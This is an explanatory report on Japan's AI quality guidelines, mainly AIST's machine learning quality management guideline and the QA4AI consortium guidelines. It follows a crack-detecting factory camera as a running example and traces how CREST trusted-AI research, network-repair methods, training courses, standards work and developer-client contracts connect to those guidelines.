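The more a customer expects, the higher the standard for the other four, so QA4AI stresses balance. An excellent model does not make up for poor data or a product that fails dangerously. A modest model may be good enough if the customer understands its limits. If the factory expects no missed cracks and the model cannot achieve that, the team can improve the model, have a worker check doubtful parts, or persuade the factory to expect less.

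A team would gather much the same evidence about the data and the model for QA4AI as for AIST: test results for each condition, checks for bias and trials with altered images. But QA4AI does not tie the number of combinations to a risk level, so the team would have to decide whether 12 were enough. QA4AI focuses more on how the team works and what the customer believes. AIST excludes organisational planning and resources but covers updates and the division of work between companies. For the camera, AIST's levels would help more in deciding how much to test, while QA4AI's axes would help more in finding out whether the supplier and the factory want the same thing.

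QA4AI also provides guides for specific kinds of products, including automated driving, factory processes and smart speakers. AIST kept its main guideline general and expects users to adapt it to their own fields. AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* helps them with worked examples and forms for planning and recording the work.

### Who sets the pass mark?

Neither guideline specifies what share of cracks the camera must catch. AIST's performance levels indicate how strictly the team must meet a target, but the company or its contract sets the target. One factory could choose a detection rate of 95% and another 99.9%, and both could follow AIST's guideline in full. Neither guideline specifies the amount of data either, and developers estimate it from trials or past experience.

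AIST asks the team to set its criteria before the test and record its reasons, which makes it harder to relax the criteria after a disappointing result. Seo had wanted a standard that would define how much is enough. The guideline only partly provides this, since it gives teams an agreed way to decide but no number. A general guideline could hardly set one, because a missed crack matters much more in a brake than in a toy.

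AIST also warns about a common kind of contract in which the customer supplies the data and the developer promises a certain accuracy on it. The customer is then responsible for whether the data suits the product. If the factory supplied no photographs taken in dim light, the developer could meet the target with a camera that fails on the night shift. A customer who cannot check the data should pay the developer to check it, and the contract should state this.

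Both guidelines are voluntary. AIST labels some provisions of its guideline "normative", but these apply only to companies that have chosen to follow it.

### Generative AI

AIST wrote its main guideline for tasks that have a right answer. The guideline mostly assumes supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and excludes problems where the developers cannot supply the answer, such as building a game-playing program that plays better than they do. It fits generative AI poorly because a request for a summary, for example, has many acceptable answers, and because the company selling the product often did not train the model.

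The fourth edition addresses this second difficulty in a short passage on foundation models, large models that other companies adapt to their own uses. A company that orders a custom model can divide the work by contract. A company that uses a foundation model has no such contract with its maker and cannot expect the maker to carry out checks for each product. It therefore has to study the information the maker provides and fill in whatever is missing for its own purpose, and it remains responsible for testing and monitoring.

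AIST's annex to the fourth edition also covers the risk that a model may reproduce its training data almost word for word. A product developer cannot judge that risk without information that only the model's maker has. AIST recommends choosing models, free or paid, whose makers disclose enough for quality management. This advice is sensible, but it depends on makers' willingness to disclose, which the annex can only encourage.

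The same committee then wrote two separate guidelines. AIST's *Generative AI Quality Management Guideline* appeared in May 2025, for companies that lead the development of systems and services using generative AI. The *Multimodal AI Quality Management Guideline* followed in March 2026, for AI that handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images. NEDO, whose support for AIST's guidelines had stopped at the end of fiscal 2023, paid for the multimodal guideline under a 2025 contract on AI safety. Both guidelines are voluntary on the same terms as the main one.

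QA4AI instead added chapters on language models to its existing guidelines. SmartHR's *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025), a talk on quality assurance for products that contain language models, lists both the April 2025 edition of the QA4AI guidelines and AIST's main guideline in its references.

Criteria for language models are harder to apply than those for a crack detector. In a guide from the AI 品質マネジメントイニシアティブ (AI Quality Management Initiative), Asei Sugiyama of Citadel AI explains that developers could judge earlier systems, such as image classifiers, by their accuracy. The many criteria that QA4AI and others list for language models cover ethics as well as the quality of the answers, and ethics is extremely hard to measure. If the factory's camera also wrote a report on each defect, the 24 combinations would still help the team choose test photographs, but the team would also have to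 define a good report and decide who should grade thousands of them. Sugiyama describes using another language model as the grader. The grader can make mistakes too, so the team would need to compare a sample of its grades with those of people who know the parts.

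## How does research reach the guidelines, and how do the guidelines reach companies?

Research reaches the AIST guideline mainly through its writers, who cite international work on testing and a good deal of their own research, but apparently nothing from the CREST trusted AI projects. The guidelines reach companies through tools, courses, standards work and an industry consortium. These channels are evidence that the guidelines circulate, but much weaker evidence of how many firms follow them.

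### People with a foot in both camps

Of the 12 project leaders and 12 advisors in CREST's trusted AI area, only Isao Echizen of NII appears on AIST's committee lists. He leads the CREST project on fake media. The fourth edition of the AIST guideline lists him as a committee member for fiscal 2023, but he was not on the committee for the first edition or on the 2020 list in the second. AIST credits authors section by section but does not list Echizen. He could comment on drafts, but nothing shows what he contributed.

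| Person | Role in JST research | Role in the guidelines | What the link concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isao Echizen | Leads a CREST project | AIST committee member, fiscal 2023 | AI quality, contribution unknown |
| Hironori Washizaki | CREST area advisor; leads part of Engineerable AI | On none of the three AIST lists | AI quality, through Engineerable AI |
| Fuyuki Ishikawa | Leads Engineerable AI | Co-wrote an article on the QA4AI guidelines | AI quality, outside CREST |
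| Yusuke Kawamoto | Leads an AIST group with a PRESTO project | On AIST's drafting task force; co-wrote the security part | AI quality, outside CREST |
| Shin Nakajima | No post in the CREST area | Chairs the AIST committee | Shares an employer, NII, with several CREST leaders |
| Toshihiro Kamishima | CREST area advisor | AIST cites a 2012 paper | Fairness, but long before CREST |
| Masataka Goto | Leads a CREST project | None documented | Shared employer, AIST |

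Ishikawa is the best placed to move ideas between research and practice. *QA4AI Guideline for Quality Assurance of AI Systems* (Ishikawa, Ogawa and Nishi, 2022) presented the consortium's work to control engineers while Ishikawa was running Engineerable AI. Hideto Ogawa of Hitachi also sat on AIST's committee from the first edition onwards, so the two guidelines shared an expert. Washizaki, a software engineer at Waseda University, advises the CREST area and leads Engineerable AI's work on a development framework. CREST research could therefore reach the guidelines through colleagues, though there is no record of a result doing so.

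AIST develops the guideline in Kawamoto's group, the *Continuum Computing Trustworthiness Research Group*, where Nakajima is a guest researcher. The group lists a PRESTO project on combining formal methods with statistics, but not the PRESTO area that funds it.

The two communities also had a chance to meet at conferences. At the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's meeting in May 2024, members of four CREST teams organised sessions on computational social science, people working alongside AI, trust, and democracy. Nakajima and colleagues from AIST and Fujitsu ran a separate session on machine learning quality.

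### What did CREST decide "trusted" means?

In November 2023 the CREST area's advisors complained that some projects had not made clear what they meant by trusted AI. According to JST's mid-term file, project leaders and advisors then discussed the question in four mixed groups at two sessions in 2024.

Toshikazu Fukushima of CRDS helped them prepare by organising seminars on how other fields had studied trust and helping to set up a session where experts presented the latest AI governance policy and AI quality guidelines. That session is the most direct documented contact between the CREST teams and the guidelines. JST's account does not name the speakers or say which guidelines they covered.

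The first discussion was confused because some teams talked only about how well the AI should perform and ignored the person who had to rely on it. Fukushima's model separated trustworthiness, meaning qualities of the AI that data can back up, from trust, which is a person's own judgement and may have no such backing. Many of the teams found this distinction easy to accept.

The crack-detecting camera is reliable if it finds cracks at the required rate under the stated lighting. Its trustworthiness also depends on evidence about other qualities, such as security. The worker's trust is separate, because the worker might ignore a good camera or stop properly checking parts that a bad one has passed.

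JST reports that teams which had aimed only at "quality assurance (reliability)" were starting to put trustworthiness at the centre. JST was using "quality assurance" in a narrow sense, so this need not mean a move away from industry. AIST's idea of quality already includes fairness, privacy and security, and AIST hopes that companies will show users the quality they have achieved so that users can be confident in the product. This is close to what Fukushima means by trustworthiness. QA4AI goes a little further towards trust, since one of its axes concerns what customers expect.

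The change brought CREST's aims closer to those of the guidelines, but it was much less help to a company that has to test a product. AIST turns each quality into levels, tests and records, while the CREST discussions produced definitions and sorted the 12 teams into four groups, such as "solving social problems" and "human-AI cooperation".

Research on trust could still fill a gap in the AIST guideline. The crack camera gets its lower safety level because a worker checks every part, so that level is justified only if the worker really checks. Seiji Yamada's CREST team has built a prototype of its chest X-ray system meant to detect misplaced trust and give the doctor a cue to correct it. A factory could use something similar to test whether its human check justifies the lower level, though neither AIST nor JST reports such a use.

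### Where AIST got its ideas

AIST derived its first list of internal qualities from an analysis of failures, not from a particular research programme. In the first edition, the committee imagined a model giving a wrong answer and worked backwards through the possible causes:

- Was there a mistake in the training program or the program that runs the model?
- Had the developers foreseen this kind of case?
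- Did they use data for it in training and evaluation?
- Did the model give the right answer when it first went into use?

Each cause became a quality to manage. This method produced seven qualities, and AIST then added uniformity as an eighth.

AIST also compared its list with the QA4AI guidelines of May 2019. It took 30 checklist items from three of QA4AI's axes and matched 22 to its own internal qualities and seven to external quality. The remaining item, on ownership, confidentiality and privacy, had no counterpart. AIST added privacy as an external quality in 2022, although it does not credit QA4AI. The committee regarded the two guidelines as complementary, with QA4AI's as a reference book for engineers and its own as a fuller account of what a company must do over a product's whole life.

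AIST drew on published research for techniques. The fourth edition has 254 references, including 176 academic works. None is recognisably a product of the CREST trusted AI area, and the list contains no CREST grant number. AIST thanks only NEDO in the foreword and on its publication page. A cited paper could still list a CREST grant in its funding notes, so an indirect contribution is possible. It is also unclear whether CREST research contributed to the QA4AI guidelines or to AIST's newer guidelines on generative and multimodal AI.

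Timing explains only part of this. Takeuchi's team published its test for attention maps in 2024, too late for the December 2023 edition. But the first CREST teams had been working for three years by then, and Echizen was on the committee. A more likely reason is that few of the projects dealt with the questions product testers ask.

Kamishima's paper on reducing prejudice in classifiers is the closest to an exception. AIST cites it in both the second and fourth editions of the guidelines. But the paper dates from 2012, eight years before the CREST area began, so the citations show only that AIST and JST valued the same expert.

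Research by the guideline's own contributors is much easier to find. Nakajima wrote the part on software testing, and the references include eight works that Nakajima wrote or co-wrote. Kawamoto co-wrote the part on security, and the references include a survey of threats by Kawamoto and three other contributors to the guideline. AIST also published three companion reports on techniques for evaluating and improving quality, one a year from 2021 to 2023. Joining the committee is probably a better way to get research into the guideline than only publishing a paper.

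### Repairing a network without breaking it

Engineerable AI started from problems that the guidelines describe. JST's *機械学習を用いたシステムの高品質化・実用化を加速する“Engineerable AI”技術の開発* presents it as a joint effort by machine learning and software engineering researchers, with trials in automated driving and medicine. Partners include Kyushu University, Waseda University and the National Cancer Center.

Its best-documented result is a way to correct an image recogniser. Suppose a self-driving car often mistakes pedestrians for motorcyclists. Retraining the network on more pictures of pedestrians would change millions of parameters, the numbers that determine the network's output, and so run into the CACE problem.

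NII and Kyushu University's *画像識別AIの誤識別リスクを効果的・効率的に低減する技術を開発* (2023) describes how Ishikawa's team changes only selected parameters:

1. Sort the errors into types, such as "pedestrian taken for motorcyclist" or "train taken for bus".
2. For each type, narrow down the parameters responsible. Software engineers call this fault localisation, and use it on ordinary programs to find the faulty lines.
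3. Search for changes to those parameters that correct the error.
4. Combine the changes for the different types, giving more weight to the more dangerous errors.

The last step matters because two repairs may conflict. Suppose, with invented weights, that mistaking a pedestrian for a motorcyclist adds 10 points to the risk score and mistaking a train for a bus adds 1. A change that removes five pedestrian errors but adds 20 train errors makes the network less accurate, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it lowers the risk score by 50 − 20 = 30 points.

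A working group that included people from car companies drew up a prototype safety benchmark with 12 types of error at three levels of risk. On this benchmark, the team repaired several types of error together, which earlier methods had struggled to do. The announcement does not state how far the risk score fell, so a carmaker could not tell from it whether the improvement was large enough to matter. The result also depends on how the working group ranked the errors, and another company might rank them differently.

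Other members of the project took different approaches to the same problem. NII and Fujitsu used a network's training history to find changes that would not damage its performance on important objects. Fujitsu led a trial of this method on AI for public security in autumn 2022, and the partners reported that it limited the loss of performance. Researchers at Kyushu University applied the visual style of images that had caused failures to the training data, so that engineers did not have to describe the failure in words. Their later method changes the network's structure as well as its parameters.

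In 2023 the project planned to combine these methods into one framework and try it with companies that had different driving data and safety policies. Its remaining work on driving complements Ichiro Hasuo's ERATO project, which dealt with planning and control, while Engineerable AI concentrated on perception.

The documented influence here runs from the guidelines to the research. Ishikawa's team cites AIST and QA4AI for the principle that developers should analyse different kinds of error case by case and reduce the risk of each. AIST's fourth edition cites none of the repair papers named in the announcement, although two had appeared by 2022. It does cite a 2018 paper on test criteria for deep learning whose authors include Lei Ma and Jianjun Zhao, who later led the work at Kyushu. Once again, the work AIST used predated the JST project.

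For a developer, the repair method is the JST-funded research that most closely matches the guidelines. The makers of the crack camera can use AIST's check after retraining to detect that something has gone wrong, and a repair method gives them a possible way to fix it.

### Tools and training

AIST released the Reference Guide and Qunomon, an open set of tools for testing the quality of AI systems, for companies to use alongside the guideline. It also put the fourth edition under a Creative Commons licence that lets companies copy and adapt the text if they credit AIST.

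Namba, Okamoto and colleagues (2024), in *AIモジュールの開発における安全品質管理方法*, describe an assessment sheet based on the guideline. The sheet takes a team through safety, usefulness, fairness, privacy and security, and leaves a record that the team can show to partners or the public. This is evidence that people in industry have turned the guideline into a document for practical use. But the two lead authors are from Panasonic and also sit on the AIST committee, so the sheet is only weak evidence about companies that had no part in writing the guideline. Namba, Okamoto and colleagues hope the sheet will help to improve quality, but their summary reports no measured improvement.

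AIST's *AI品質マネジメント講座 第6期のご案内* (2025) reaches a wider audience by offering training to people who plan, order, develop or test AI systems at work. In 2025, AIST scheduled three four-session courses in Tokyo and a summer camp. The repeated courses suggest steady demand, but attending one may not change how a participant's company builds AI systems.

### Standards and government guidance

AIST wanted its guideline to fill the gaps that machine learning leaves in IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard. The AI Quality Management Initiative's *Consortium* also credits AIST with contributions to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report on functional safety and AI, but does not specify which parts came from the Japanese guideline. A technical report like this informs engineers but sets no requirements that companies must meet.

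In Japan, plant safety was an early field to get its own AI guidance. In November 2020, five months after AIST's first edition, METI, the labour ministry and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency completed guidance on judging the reliability of AI in industrial plants. The agency sent a revised version to prefectures with a notice, *プラント保安分野におけるAI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), asking them to pass it on to local authorities. The timing and METI's involvement make a connection with AIST likely. The notice is advisory and does not require compliance.

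Two more recent documents cover related subjects. The government updated the appendix to its *AI Guidelines for Business* in March 2026, and the Japan AI Safety Institute published version 1.02 of its *データ品質マネジメントガイドブック* (2026), a guidebook to managing data quality, in May. AIST's standards work includes data quality, and its Initiative says it has close ties with the AI Safety Institute, but neither fact shows that either document drew on the AIST guideline.

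There is firmer evidence that the guidelines have reached government officials. The Prime Minister's Office has posted AIST's generative AI guideline as "reference material 9" in a set of official papers. Seo also gave a presentation on AI quality management to the government's Consumer Commission in November 2025.

### What developer and client agree

The Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry group, has pointed out that the guidelines address quality for end users, not what a developer and its client should agree on. This is largely fair. AIST reserves "user" for the person who ultimately uses the product, while METI's guidelines on AI contracts use it for the company that orders the system.

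AIST does suggest, however, that a client could adapt the guideline into a contract specification, and that a developer could use it to estimate the work and the price. The two companies still have to negotiate the details. For the crack camera, these include who supplies photographs taken in dim light, what happens if the detection rate falls short, and who pays for retraining when the factory changes a material.

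The AI Quality Management Initiative has worked on this problem. AIST set it up as a consortium in December 2024, with Seo as chair, because Japan had no industry association for AI businesses. It has been active since April 2025, and in March 2026 it produced a framework for agreements between developers and clients. The framework could be more useful to a small supplier than another list of qualities, if clients accept it too.

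The Initiative also collects practical advice in its *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), which covers the evaluation of generative AI, risk analysis and staff training, and includes Citadel AI's chapter on using one language model to grade another. The Initiative tells prospective members that they will no longer have to worry about how far to take quality evaluation, which is very close to Seo's original aim. So far this is a promise, and AIST's list of achievements contains publications, tools and standards work, but no count of companies that follow the guideline and no comparison of products made with and without it.
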